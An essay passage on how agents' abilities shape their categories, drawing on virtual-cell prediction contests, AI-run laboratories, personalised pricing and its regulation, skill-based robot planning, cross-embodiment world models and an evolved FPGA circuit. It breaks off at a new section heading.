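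The 2026 contest was harder. Arc Institute staff knocked down genes in six cell lines and withheld the results, showing contestants only untreated cells and a list of genes (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). Three of the six lines determined the final ranking. Illumina won with a score of 0.44, ahead of two independent researchers who had combined 222 public datasets and scored 0.33. According to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), the leading teams all started from measurements of the same knockdowns in other cell types and adjusted them to the new one. They could do this because data from two other cell lines already covered 298 of the 300 genes.

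The models adjusted their predictions too little between cell lines. For a given silenced gene, the best models' predictions for different cell lines had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, compared with only 0.55 for the measured responses. The models also predicted too many changes. A typical knockdown significantly altered a few dozen genes, but Illumina's model predicted about 500. An agent that relied on these models would apply a grouping of genes from one type of cell to another where it no longer fits.

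Google DeepMind's CellGemma, published on 1 December 2026, does better on a broad set of tests. Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues trained it to predict how each response differs from the average, so that it could not succeed by repeating the average (*Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, 2026). It recovered 49 per cent of the achievable signal, compared with 33 per cent for the average and 31 per cent for the best earlier model of similar breadth.

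CellGemma can also simulate genetic and drug screens. Wang and colleagues used it to simulate silencing every gene in thyroid cancer cells, and treating the cells with 15,000 compounds, to find ways to increase a surface protein that engineered immune cells can recognise. The simulations narrowed the choice, but researchers still needed laboratory tests to learn what the compounds do. They tested some of the suggestions and found compounds that worked, although the effects varied between cell lines.

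### Laboratories where an AI system chooses the experiments

Some AI systems choose which genes to silence next. *Beyond Fixed Acquisition Functions* (2026) describes BioDiscoveryAgent and PerTurboAgent, in which a language model chooses genes using earlier results and software tools. Researchers can test such methods without a laboratory by using the results of a finished screen. *Soft Strategy Selection for Batch-Mode Active Learning* (2026) does this with 709 knockdowns in human immune cells and 514 in mouse cells. Its algorithm selects a little under half of the results over six rounds, each of which would take weeks in a real laboratory. People had already made every intervention in these screens, so the algorithm only selected which results to use.

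For two decades, robots have carried out experiments that software selected. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes Adam, a system that Ross King and colleagues built to find out what yeast genes do. Adam stored rival hypotheses as logical statements, chose experiments that would distinguish them, used laboratory robots to run the experiments and updated the probability of each hypothesis. King's group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden now combines this approach with language models. The new system recommends yeast experiments and interprets the results, but King says people are still essential for setting priorities (Wik, 2026, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*).

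AutoDNA, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is the most extensive recent example, though it makes DNA instead of silencing genes. It plans experiments and writes the code for more than 20 kinds of instrument. In one run of about 203 hours, it carried out 11,382 steps to store digital data in DNA and read it back, according to 网易科技's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026). People mostly cleared waste and refilled supplies. In another task, it varied the ingredients and reaction times until its yield matched one that human experts had achieved.

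Such complete loops remain uncommon in biomedicine. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) calls the evidence for them "still often anecdotal", partly because each biological test is slow and costly. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) describes ProtoPilot, which writes and corrects instructions for laboratory robots but starts only after a person has set the objective. The successes are mostly better yields, useful molecules and confirmed hypotheses. They do not show whether an AI system that chose its own interventions would group genes as biologists do.

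AutoDNA's designers also gave it human categories of action. The system reads instrument manuals and reduces each device to a few basic services described in ordinary language, such as "transfer" and "mix" for a pipette. It can combine these services for days without a break, but they are still the operations that the manufacturers intended for human users.

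## Prices set separately for each shopper

Changing a price is a familiar human action, but pricing software can do it separately for each customer. A shopkeeper with one price tag has to charge everyone the same.

Suppose two groups of shoppers buy the same product. At a price of p dollars, the first group buys 100 − 5p units and the second buys 100 − p, with a minimum of zero for each group. Each extra dollar reduces sales by five units in the first group and by one in the second. When everyone pays the same price, total sales are 200 − 6p for prices up to 20 dollars. The shopkeeper can ignore the difference between the groups, because the price alone determines total sales.

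Software that charges the groups separately has two prices to set.

| First group pays | Second group pays | Average of the two prices | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 140 |
| 6 | 14 | 10 | 156 |
| 14 | 6 | 10 | 124 |
| 8 | 20 | 14 | 140 |

The first three rows have the same average price but different sales, so changing the average is now an ambiguous manipulation, like changing total cholesterol. The first and last rows have different averages but the same sales. Sales depend only on 5p₁ + p₂, a weighted sum that counts the first group's price five times. This one number is still enough to predict sales, but it sorts prices into different categories than the average does.

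When everyone paid the same price, the average and the weighted sum could each be worked out from the other, so "the price" could refer to both and nobody had to choose between them. The shopkeeper's old predictions still hold once prices are set separately, since charging everyone 10 dollars still sells 140 units. But the average and the weighted sum can now change independently, so the seller has to decide which of them to track.

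That decision depends on the effect of interest. The seller sells 140 units in both the first and last rows, but earns 1,400 dollars in the first and 2,080 in the last, so a seller who cares about revenue has to distinguish them. The single price that earns the most is 50 dollars, which brings in 2,500 from the second group but drives the first group away. Charging only the first group 10 dollars earns another 500, and the second group still pays 50. Separate prices can therefore help some shoppers, but if the shop used to charge everyone 10 dollars, the second group would now pay five times as much.

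Different prices do not by themselves make the average useless. In this example,

total sales = 2 × (100 − 3 × average price − C),

where 3 is the average number of sales that an extra dollar costs in each group, and C is the covariance between price and price sensitivity. C is positive when the more sensitive group pays more and negative when it pays less. It is −8 at prices of 6 and 14, and +8 at 14 and 6. If a seller hands out high and low prices at random within both groups, C is zero and the average predicts sales as well as ever. (With curved demand, the spread of prices would matter too.) The average fails when the seller *targets* prices at people according to how they respond.

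### What an estimated price effect means

Economists who want to know how a price affects sales can't just compare the two, because a surge in demand may raise both. They often use an *instrument*, something that shifts the price and affects sales only through it, such as a rise in delivery costs. They then estimate the price's effect by dividing the resulting change in sales by the change in price.

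Tsao and colleagues examine what this estimate means when the supposed cause is an aggregate and the researcher cannot see its components. In the example, an instrument that raises both prices by a dollar gives an estimate of −6 sales per dollar on the average price. One that raises only the first group's price gives −10, and one that raises only the second group's price gives −2. Each estimate is correct for the price change its instrument made, but a seller can't use it to predict what will happen if the average rises in some other way. For example, cutting the first group's price by 2 dollars and raising the second group's by 4 increases the average by 1 dollar, and sales go up by 6.

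Tsao and colleagues identify two main situations in which the estimate can be trusted. In *proportional aggregation*, each component's effect is proportional to its weight in the aggregate, as it would be here if both groups were equally sensitive. In an *instrument-tuned intervention*, the planned change affects the components in the same proportions as the instrument did. They call the second condition highly contrived, but it holds automatically for a shop with one price tag, as it would for schools with a fixed timetable.

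Researchers can check for this problem with the Sargan test, which tests whether different instruments produce the same estimate. In simulations with 1,000 observations each, the test worked well when two instruments were both strongly related to the aggregate, but with a strict threshold it had very little power if either was weak. Passing the test doesn't prove that the components have the same effect, because two instruments that raise the components in the same proportions will produce the same estimate even if the effects differ. Another remedy is to change how the components are added up, for example by replacing the average price with 5p₁ + p₂, but this requires already knowing how each group responds.

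The problem also arises outside shops. For example, Daron Acemoglu and colleagues used national savings rates as an instrument to estimate how gross domestic product affects democracy. If growth from oil and growth from manufacturing affect democracy differently, as they might, an estimate based on savings would not measure the effect of either one.

### Pricing tools in use

In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection regulator, published early staff findings on what it calls *surveillance pricing*, the use of personal data to target prices. The staff had studied documents from six companies, including Mastercard and McKinsey, that supply pricing tools or advice and together had at least 250 clients. Some tools set prices for a whole group of stores. Others estimate how sensitive a particular person is to price and produce a price or discount for that person.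 Their inputs can include location, past purchases, mouse movements and how much of a video someone watches. Several suppliers said their tools raised clients' revenue by 2 to 5 per cent.

The staff concluded that a price was becoming less of a "static feature of a good", because the same good might have different prices for different people. The evidence for individual pricing was weaker than this suggests, since many of the examples were hypothetical and some suppliers denied that their tools set individual prices. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) accused the outgoing majority of rushing out the summaries after only a couple of months of receiving documents.

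Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes a more direct test, which the think tank ran in September 2025 with Consumer Reports and the journalism organisation More Perfect Union. The researchers had 437 volunteers shop on Instacart, a US grocery delivery platform. In each of five tests, volunteers put the same 18 to 20 items from the same store into their online carts at the same time, then sent in screenshots. After discarding incomplete or incorrect entries, the researchers analysed 193 entries.

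About 74 per cent of the items appeared at more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13 per cent above the lowest, and in some cases 23 per cent. One store's eggs cost from $3.99 to $4.79 a dozen. The price of a whole basket varied by about 7 per cent. In one test, volunteers sitting together in a conference room saw the same kind of variation, so differences in location cannot explain it.

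Instacart told the researchers that it assigned shoppers to prices at random and used no personal data in these tests. It stopped the tests on 22 December 2025. In a statement quoted in BGR's *Instacart Ends AI Price Experiment After Consumer Reports Investigation*, it said that two families buying the same items from the same store at the same time would now "see the same prices — period". But according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, retailers and food brands can still test different promotions and discounts on different customers. Discounts also change what people pay, so the platform has ended only one of two ways to charge shoppers different amounts.

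### Do the groups match ordinary categories of people?

Most of Instacart's shoppers fell into what Groundwork Collaborative calls price groups, whose members saw identical prices for every item. One store had seven such groups. The researchers checked whether age, race, gender, income or previous use of Instacart explained the price differences, and found no meaningful link. The tests averaged fewer than 40 usable shoppers each, so the researchers could have missed a small link, but the result fits Instacart's account.

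These groups were drawn at random, so the fact that they match no ordinary category of people isn't evidence of a new way of classifying customers. A random draw creates groups that resemble one another, so a seller can attribute any difference in their purchases to the prices. In 2024 Instacart's chief executive said the technology helped find which categories of products customers were more price-sensitive about. If that was the purpose here, the software was learning to classify products rather than shoppers.

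Many of the customer segments in the FTC findings are familiar, such as new parents and first-time car buyers. Others group people by how they are likely to respond to an offer. In one example, a pharmacy sends a special offer to occasional customers who might stop shopping there, but not to regular customers, who would probably buy the product anyway. Applied strictly, this rule puts a loyal customer and a stranger in urgent need in the same category, since a discount would not change what either buys. People don't usually think of these two as the same kind of customer, though the reason for grouping them is easy to explain.

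It is unknown whether any seller sorts shoppers into groups that people could not easily describe. The FTC removed or combined information that might reveal trade secrets, and the documents did not fully explain how the tools produce some of their conclusions about customers.

Published social data allow a more open test. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (Huang, Lu and Tolbert, 2025) applied the method that had recovered El Niño from weather maps to data from a US job-training programme that assigned places at random. A neural network estimated how each person's income was likely to change, given their age, years of education and whether they received training. A second algorithm then grouped people with similar predictions.

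When Huang and colleagues asked the algorithm for two groups, it put mainly younger people with training in one and mainly older people without it in the other. Education began to affect the grouping when they asked for three or four groups. The algorithm grouped many untrained participants under about 20 with trained ones, but it separated trained from untrained people more often at older ages. This suggests that training did less for the young. In an ordinary statistical analysis, people above the average age also gained significantly more from training.

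No everyday word describes these combinations of age and training, but the dividing line at about age 20 is easy to recognise. The method had little chance of finding anything stranger, because people had already described each participant by age, education and training. Of these, only training was an intervention. Huang and colleagues note that without random assignment, their groups could reflect who received training rather than its effects.

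They also regrouped 3,347 people from an experiment that gave some of them a free subscription to the liberal *Washington Post* or the conservative *Washington Times*. The original analysis estimated that both papers shifted readers slightly towards liberal views. When the algorithm's groups replaced age, gender, voting history and other background variables, each paper appeared to shift readers towards its own politics. Neither analysis found a statistically significant effect, so the change mostly shows how much a weak result can depend on the choice of categories.

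### New laws on personal prices

Whether sellers may use these tools is increasingly a legal question. Legislators in at least 30 US states considered pricing bills in 2026, according to *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools* (Durbin and D'Innocenzio, 2026). The FTC also proposed a policy warning that businesses may break the law by using personal data to set individual prices without disclosing it. New York State has required such disclosure since November 2025.

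Some places have gone further and banned surveillance pricing. New Jersey banned it for groceries in July 2026, covering data from websites and from sensors and cameras in shops (MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries*, 2026). The state also stopped shops from introducing new electronic shelf labels for a year (PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels*, 2026). In November the New York City Council approved a ban on using personal data to charge customers different prices for the same goods or services (Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*). The privacy organisation EPIC also lists bans in Seattle, Maryland and Connecticut (*New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*). A Californian bill passed both houses but missed the deadline for a final vote (Gizmodo's *California's Surveillance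 Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk*).

Retailers also insist that they don't do this. Walmart, which is installing digital price tags across its US stores, says it does not use them to charge individual shoppers more. "We price the product, not the person," its chief executive wrote in September.

The actions open to a seller therefore depend on law and reputation as well as technology. A ban takes away an action that the software could still perform, and can make "the price" a single variable again. The New York City ban would do this only in part. It covers prices based on personal data, so a purely random test like the one Instacart described would seem to fall outside it. By the formula above, random variation is also the kind that interferes least with treating the average price as a cause.

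### Haggling and coupons

Sellers have long set prices partly according to who is buying, as the FTC (2024) acknowledged when it began its inquiry. Market traders haggled with each customer long before computers, and coupons give lower prices to people who take the trouble to collect them. Instacart's programme also resembled the common practice of charging different prices at different branches, according to Fortune (2025).

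The objection is largely right, and it weakens the case for explaining the concept of "the price" by what people can do. Shopkeepers could always charge two customers differently. The single price became normal when price tags replaced haggling, which Groundwork Collaborative dates to more than a century ago. People adopted a practice that made one number sufficient, although they could have kept charging different prices. Economists also formed the finer categories without software. In 1920, Arthur Pigou distinguished several kinds of price discrimination, including the extreme case in which a seller charges the most that a buyer would pay for each unit.

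Software has made it easier to set and test separate prices. A trader who bargains with one person at a time learns little about how thousands of others would respond. Software can change many prices at once, compare the results and use them to choose the next prices. As with niacin and HDL, being able to intervene matters much more once someone tests what the intervention does.

The size of the price gap can still decide which categories are worth using. Suppose a seller charges the two groups $9.65 and $10.35, a gap of about 7 per cent, like the one between Instacart baskets. Total sales are then 141.4, while an estimate based on the average price gives 140, an error of 1 per cent. At $6 and $14, the error is about 10 per cent. If targeted prices vary no more than Instacart's random ones did, the average will remain a good approximation for most purposes, and a seller with limited capacity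 might reasonably keep using it.

Legislators have also had to deal with coupons. The California Assembly's *AB 2564* (2026) would have allowed discounts if their criteria were public and the retailer offered them to everyone who qualified. For example, a shop could have charged students less, but not members of a group that only its software could identify.

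## Robots whose vocabulary is computed from their skills

Engineers can start from a list of a robot's skills and compute which categories it needs for planning. This makes the effect of abilities on categories easier to isolate in robots than in doctors, biologists and shopkeepers, who formed their categories over decades and for many reasons.

*From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) compares three versions of a task in which a robot has to fetch a key and open a lock. The first is on a small grid, the second is on a much larger grid, and the third uses a real robot with cameras and many joints. Without ready-made skills, each version is harder than the last. But if the robot can already approach the key, pick it up, approach the lock and open it, the same four facts are enough for planning in all three: whether the robot is near the key, whether it is next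 to the lock, whether it holds the key and whether the lock is open.

### Where a skill can start and where it ends

Konidaris and colleagues model a skill as an *option*, which consists of a program that controls the robot's movements, a rule for when to stop, and an *initiation set* containing all the states in which the skill can start. The option's *effect set* contains all the states the robot might be in afterwards. For "open the door", the initiation set might contain every state in which the robot stands in front of a closed, unlocked door. These states can differ in other ways, such as the lighting or the exact angle of the robot's elbow.

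A *symbol* is a name for a set of states, together with a test for whether the current state belongs to it. A planner must use symbols to work out whether a sequence of skills is certain to succeed, and Konidaris and colleagues start from this task to find out which symbols a robot should have. For a plan with two skills, the planner's task takes three steps.

1. Check that every state the robot might start in belongs to the first skill's initiation set.
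2. Work out all the states that the first skill might lead to from there. This set is the skill's *image*.
3. Check that every state in the image belongs to the second skill's initiation set.

Longer plans repeat the last two steps. The goal counts as one more skill, which can start only in the goal states.

The procedure uses only initiation sets and images, so a robot that can represent these can judge any plan. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2014), in *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*, argue that representing them is also necessary. A plan is certain to work exactly when every check succeeds, so any other correct test must give the same answers.

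The 2014 paper qualifies the claim that the symbols are necessary. In some environments a shortcut works just as well, for example if every skill sets a row of switches that show which skills can start next. The paper argues that for any such shortcut, someone could construct an environment in which it fails. The symbols are therefore necessary for a method that has to work everywhere, but a particular robot in a particular room might manage with fewer.

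### Two symbols for each skill

Images can be arbitrarily complicated. If a skill takes every starting state to its own unrelated end state, no short list of symbols can describe what the skill does.

The simplest skills are *subgoal options*, each of which leads to the same set of end states wherever it starts. *Active Exploration for Learning Symbolic Representations* (Andersen and Konidaris, 2017) gives the example of walking to your kitchen, which has the same result whichever room you come from. The image of such a skill is always its whole effect set, so the robot needs one symbol for the skill's initiation set, where it can start, and one for its effect set, where it ends. That makes 2n symbols for n skills (Konidaris, 2015, *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop*), or fewer if some of the sets coincide. A planner can draw an arrow from one skill to another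 whenever the first skill's effect set lies inside the second's initiation set. Any path along the arrows is a plan that will work, provided the robot can start the first skill.

Real skills rarely meet this condition exactly, but they don't have to. A robot's hand may stop slightly to the left or right of a button's centre, depending on where it came from. This makes no difference if the robot can press the button from either position.

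Many skills also change only part of the state. Walking to the kitchen doesn't change how much fuel is in your car. The robot can still plan with these skills, called *abstract subgoal options*, but it may need extra symbols if one skill undoes only part of what another achieved. The skill "walk through the door you are facing" has different results in different places, but a designer can treat it as a separate skill for each door. Andersen and Konidaris say all these conditions need to hold only approximately in practice.

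### A robot that gains a gripper

Consider a robot that can push things with its base. Its room contains a shelf, a box and a cup. The box is either by the door or in front of the shelf. The cup is on the floor, either in the open or against the wall, and either upright or on its side. Pushing the cup does not tip it over or stand it up.

A second robot can do the same and also has a gripper. It can pick up the cup only if the cup is upright and reach the shelf only if the box is out of the way.

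| Skill | Can start when | Ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Push the box to the shelf | Box by the door | Box at the shelf |
| Push the box to the door | Box at the shelf | Box by the door |
| Push the cup to the wall | Cup in the open | Cup against the wall |
| Pick up the cup | Cup upright on the floor | Cup in the gripper |
| Put the cup on the shelf | Cup in the gripper and box by the door | Cup on the shelf |

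The pushing robot has only the first three skills. They give six sets, but "box by the door" and "box at the shelf" each occur twice, so this robot needs four symbols. The gripping robot has all five skills and needs four more symbols. One of these, "cup in the gripper and box by the door", can be built from two other symbols, which leaves three new distinctions: whether the cup is upright on the floor, whether it is in the gripper and whether it is on the shelf.

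The pushing robot could never put the cup in the gripper or on the shelf. It did encounter the cup both upright and not upright, but only the gripping robot distinguishes the two. So while the cup is on the floor, the pushing robot distinguishes four situations and the gripping robot distinguishes eight.

On its own, the symbol "cup upright on the floor" cuts across the pushing robot's categories, since an upright cup may be in the open or against the wall. But the gripping robot still needs the old symbols for pushing, so its full vocabulary only divides the old categories into finer ones, as the result about nested repertoires predicts.

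The new distinction affects which plans are safe. Suppose the box is at the shelf and the cup stands upright against the wall. The gripping robot can push the box to the door, pick up the cup and put it on the shelf. If its symbols recorded only that the cup was against the wall, the robot could not be sure of picking it up, because the cup might be lying down.

### The same body with different skills

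A robot's symbols depend on the skills it plans with, not on everything its body could do. The 2014 paper illustrates this with one robot in one room. If the robot's skills take it to the middle of each wall, it needs symbols such as "at the left wall", but if they make it follow a wall to its end, it needs symbols for the corners.

A robot's categories can become coarser while its physical abilities stay the same. Konidaris imagines a robot that moves an apple between two boxes using five skills: moving its gripper above the first box, moving it above the second, placing its fingers around the apple, grasping and letting go. It needs a symbol for whether its fingers are around the apple. Since it always grasps the apple right after placing its fingers, a learning program merges these two skills into one, and that symbol disappears. Eventually a single skill, moving the apple to the other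 box, replaces all the rest. Only two symbols remain, one for each box the apple can be in. If a task requires more detail, the planner can return to the earlier skills and their symbols.

An AI system that could move single molecules might still plan with a few large skills, such as "make a litre of this medicine". Its planning categories could then be as coarse as a person's.

### A bottle, a cooler and a cupboard

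Konidaris and colleagues also tried their method on a real robot named Anathema Device, which had wheels, two arms and a depth camera. Its room contained a cooler, a cupboard, a bottle and a switch for a bright light inside the cupboard. They gave the robot ten skills, such as opening the cooler, turning the switch and picking up the bottle. The robot performed these skills 167 times in all, while the researchers recorded which skills could start in each state and how the sensor readings changed.

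A program compressed each state to 30 numbers and learned the initiation and effect sets from these records. It used probabilities instead of strict sets because real skills sometimes fail and the robot has limited data about them. Nobody specified which symbols the program should form, but most of them are easy to put into words: the robot is at the cooler, the cupboard is open, the switch is up, and the hands are empty.

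With these symbols, a standard planning program took 5 milliseconds to plan how to move the bottle from the cooler to the cupboard, and 4 milliseconds for the reverse. In both plans, the robot opens the cooler and the cupboard before it picks up the bottle, because it cannot open either one while holding something. It also turns off the light, because the glare would hide the markers it uses to find the bottle and the place to put it. It does this before opening the cupboard, because the open door blocks the switch.

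The robot has no symbol for the bottle being in the cupboard, which is an obvious category for humans. In this room the bottle can only be in the cooler, the gripper or the cupboard, so symbols for the first two places are enough. They would not be enough if the bottle could be in a fourth place. Because of an error in compressing one image, the robot also wrongly learned that driving to the cupboard has a 4 per cent chance of flipping the light switch.

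The resemblance to human categories is weak evidence that robots in general would share them, because people chose these skills and designed the furniture the skills operate for human use. The program itself only found where the boundaries between categories lie in the sensor data. Those boundaries may not be useful elsewhere, because the method ties its symbols to the current task, as *Learning Portable Representations* points out.

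### World models and unfamiliar bodies

Other robot systems learn from video without computing explicit symbols. A *world model* of this kind is a neural network that predicts what a camera will show after a robot acts. If such a model organised the world by what a body can do, its predictions should be least accurate for bodies whose abilities are least like those in its training data.

*XEWorld* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulated five two-armed robots performing the same 25 tasks in scenes that were identical apart from the robot. Chen and colleagues trained four world models on three of the robots, and all four predicted less accurately for the two robots they had not seen. To find out what made a robot hard to predict, they trained one of the models five times, leaving out a different robot each time. The prediction error correlated at 0.81 with how different the missing robot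 looked, but only at 0.55 with how different its reach was. They conclude that current models mostly match visual patterns.

Five robots are too few to establish either correlation, although the one with appearance stayed positive whichever robot was excluded. Reach is also a poor measure of what a robot can do. All five robots have two arms and can do the same tasks, so their abilities may not have differed enough to matter.

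Changing the form of the model's instructions was more revealing. The instructions had been joint angles, but the same angles put different robots into different postures. Chen and colleagues replaced the angles with a map of how the robot's pixels should move, and the visual error fell by 57 per cent for one unfamiliar robot, the Piper, and 29 per cent for the other, the Franka.

The models also had to predict where objects would go. For the Piper, these predictions were off by an average of 15.4 pixels with joint angles and 8.7 with pixel motion, slightly less than the 9.9 for familiar robots. The model could therefore predict what the Piper would do to objects once it received the actions in a form it could use. Switching to pixel motion did not improve object predictions for the Franka, which looks less like the training robots.

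Extra training on 25 recordings of the Franka reduced the visual error for that robot by 30 per cent but raised the error for one of the original robots by 69 per cent. If the model had represented physics separately from the appearance of particular robots, training on a new robot should not have raised the error for an original one so much.

### A code for action that several bodies share

Researchers have also tried to learn a common code for the actions of different bodies. Usually, one network compares the images before and after an action and summarises the change as a short list of numbers, called a *latent action*. A second network predicts the later image from the first image and the latent action.

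In *Cross-Embodiment Robot Foundation World Models with Latent Actions* (2026), Huang, Yenamandra and colleagues trained such a model on recordings of human hands, a two-armed humanoid robot and a single robot arm. For comparison, they trained a second model that encoded the recorded movements directly. Its codes for the three bodies formed three separate clusters, even when all the bodies shared one encoder. The first model's latent actions overlapped across bodies. For example, one latent action made both a human hand and a robot gripper move up and to the right.

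The overlap depended on also training the model to recover the recorded movements from the latent actions. Without this training, the latent actions of the humans and the humanoid, both filmed by head-mounted cameras, formed one cluster, and those of the single arm, filmed from the side, formed another. The network apparently sorted actions partly by camera angle.

Huang and colleagues then adapted both models to a new simulated robot with many-jointed hands. A control program proposed actions for picking up objects and putting them down, and the world model selected those whose predicted results looked most like the goal. The robot succeeded in 22 per cent of attempts with latent actions, 15 per cent with directly encoded movements, and 17 per cent when it simply averaged the proposals. Adding more kinds of body to the initial training improved the latent-action model but made the other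 worse.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SCAR*, try to make the code depend even less on the robot's body. They train another network to identify the robot from the latent action, and train the encoder to prevent this. With ten recordings of the Franka and 300 of each of three other robots, their model's squared error was 34 per cent lower than that of a model using ordinary commands. This comparison favours their model, because the latent actions came from the same video that it had to predict. In a fairer test with 50 Franka recordings, they computed the latent actions from the robot's commands. The error was at first 4 per cent higher than with ordinary commands, but 17 per cent lower after further training.

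Liu and colleagues also prove that their method can recover a shared action under certain conditions. But they assume that such an action exists and that each body carries it out in its own way. This is reasonable for robots with similar arms, but the pushing robot cannot pick up a cup. The theorem also allows a different translation for each body, so the same numbers in the code could mean "left" for one robot and "right" for another. Transferring an action correctly may therefore require knowing which robots are involved.

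### Different concepts or different codes?

Most of this evidence suggests that bodies with similar abilities have different codes for the same concepts. Huang and colleagues' two models learned from the same bodies, and whether those bodies ended up together or apart depended on how each model encoded actions. If hands and grippers changed a scene in completely different ways, a better encoding could not have brought them together.

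If symbols are computed from skills, two robots with very different arms should both need a symbol for an open cupboard, as long as both can open it and take things out. They may still need different symbols for the positions of their own arms.

These experiments do not compare bodies like those of the pushing robot and the gripping robot, where one can do something the other cannot do at all. The formal result predicts different categories for such bodies, but research on the world models of 2026 has not yet clearly tested this prediction.

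The formal result also identifies only the minimum set of distinctions a robot needs for planning, and a robot may represent much more. When Konidaris and colleagues applied their method to a computer game, the program produced 345 rules, many of them about places where the character can never stand because of solid blocks. World models represent far more, including lighting, textures and backgrounds, because their training requires them to predict whole images.

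A new goal can add distinctions too. If the gripping robot must also keep the floor dry, it has to distinguish full cups, which might spill when it picks them up, from empty ones.

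## An evolved circuit and a chess program: different categories from the same moves

The gripping robot needed a new category because it could do something the pushing robot could not. But two agents with the same possible actions can also form different categories, for example because their memories are limited or because they care about different effects. Two well-known computer searches, one for a circuit and one for good chess moves, used only actions that people could also have taken, yet produced results that people found hard to fit into their own categories.

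### A circuit that nobody designed

A *field-programmable gate array* is a chip whose circuit people can change by loading new settings into its memory. It contains a grid of small cells that can each perform a simple logical operation and pass signals to their neighbours. Engineers normally design the circuit first and then load the settings that produce it.

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used a *genetic algorithm*, a search program loosely modelled on natural selection, to choose the chip's settings. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the experiment. He used a 10 × 10 block of cells in one corner of the chip. The settings for these cells take up 1,800 bits, which allows 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible configurations, or about 10⁵⁴². The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz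 tone by giving a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other.

A clock to time the input would have made this easy, but Thompson did not provide one. One cycle of the faster tone lasts a ten-thousandth of a second, while a signal crosses a cell in less than five billionths of a second. Many people thought 100 such cells could not do the job alone.

The search worked as follows.

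1. Start with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. Load each string into the chip, play five half-second bursts of each tone, and score the circuit by how much its average output differs between the tones.
3. Keep the best string. Make 49 new ones from the old, favouring high scorers, by splicing pairs of strings together and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each.
4. Return to step 2.

None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. The last visible errors disappeared at around generation 4,100, and Thompson let the search run for roughly another thousand generations without seeing any further change. The whole search took two to three weeks and about 250,000 trials of five seconds each.

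Anyone at the same computer could have loaded the winning settings by hand. The algorithm therefore had no intervention that people lacked, although nobody would have thought to try those settings.

### Cells with no connection to the output

Engineers read a circuit by following its wires. If no chain of connections leads from a cell to the output, they assume the cell cannot affect it, and treat two configurations that differ only in such cells as the same circuit. In the evolved circuit, only about half of the cells and wires had a path to the output.

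Thompson checked the assumption by intervening. A program picked a cell at random, forced its output to stay at 0 or 1, and measured the circuit's performance. If performance dropped, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell fixed and tried another. In the end, 32 cells had to be left free, and some of them had no connected path to the output. Two working connections passed through one of these cells, but its own output was connected to nothing. Fixing that output still severely damaged the circuit. Thompson suggests that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

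Some of the cells the engineers classed as unconnected mattered, and many of those they classed as connected did not.

A few cells in one corner caused a further problem. Holding any one of them constant had an effect too small for the program to detect, but holding all of them constant did noticeable harm. Any method that treats nearly equivalent states as equivalent runs this risk, because small differences can add up.

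The circuit's performance also depended on its position on the chip. When Thompson loaded the best circuit into a different 10 × 10 region, its score fell by about 7 per cent, even though the regions are interchangeable on a digital engineer's diagram. He expected similar trouble on another chip of the same type, since no two chips are physically identical, but he tested this only by moving the circuit within one chip. The damage was easy to repair. Another member of the final population scored within 0.1 per cent of perfect in the new region, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

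Temperature also mattered, because the circuit could keep time only by the physical properties of its parts. It worked perfectly between about 26 and 36°C, the range in which it had evolved. When a 60-watt light bulb next to the chip warmed it to 43°C, the circuit began to make errors on the faster tone. When the laboratory windows were opened on a cool evening and the chip fell to 23.5°C, it made errors on the slower one.

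The genetic algorithm that produced this circuit had no categories. It stored strings of bits and their scores, and nothing in it represented "cells that matter". The circuit is therefore a solution that the usual human categories describe badly, rather than an example of alien machine thinking, as people often call it. A person found the better division by an ordinary experiment.

### The repertoire available and the repertoire used

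Digital engineers' categories work very well for the circuits they build. A logic gate is a small group of transistors that normally settles at a high or low voltage, which stands for 1 or 0. In some arrangements, the voltage wavers in between instead. Thompson points out that designers must avoid many arrangements to keep digital logic a valid description of the chip.

Rubenstein and colleagues' definition fits this case closely. Digital logic is a macro-model that holds for a limited set of allowed interventions, and designers stay within that set even though the chip accepts any string of bits. An agent's *available repertoire* is everything it could do, and its *used repertoire* is the part it seriously considers doing. Thompson's algorithm and a human engineer had the same available repertoire for this chip, but the algorithm used much more of it.

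Human engineers restrict their designs so that they can predict how a circuit will behave. To design an unrestricted circuit on paper, Thompson writes, someone would have to work with equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once. Engineers instead divide a system into parts they can understand separately, limit how the parts affect each other, and repeat this at higher and higher levels. This rules out most possible circuits. The algorithm did not need to predict a circuit's behavior, because it could try each one on the real chip and keep the best.

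We could therefore revise the idea that repertoires explain categories to say that categories depend on the used repertoire. I think this is closer to the truth, but it weakens the explanation. Engineers avoid strange circuits partly because they cannot describe them with their categories, so their categories shape what they do as much as the reverse. The claim could also become circular, because if we infer what people are willing to try from the concepts they have, no case could count against it. To test it, we would need separate evidence about the used repertoire, such as a record of the designs that engineers actually try.

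### Wireless chips that look like QR codes

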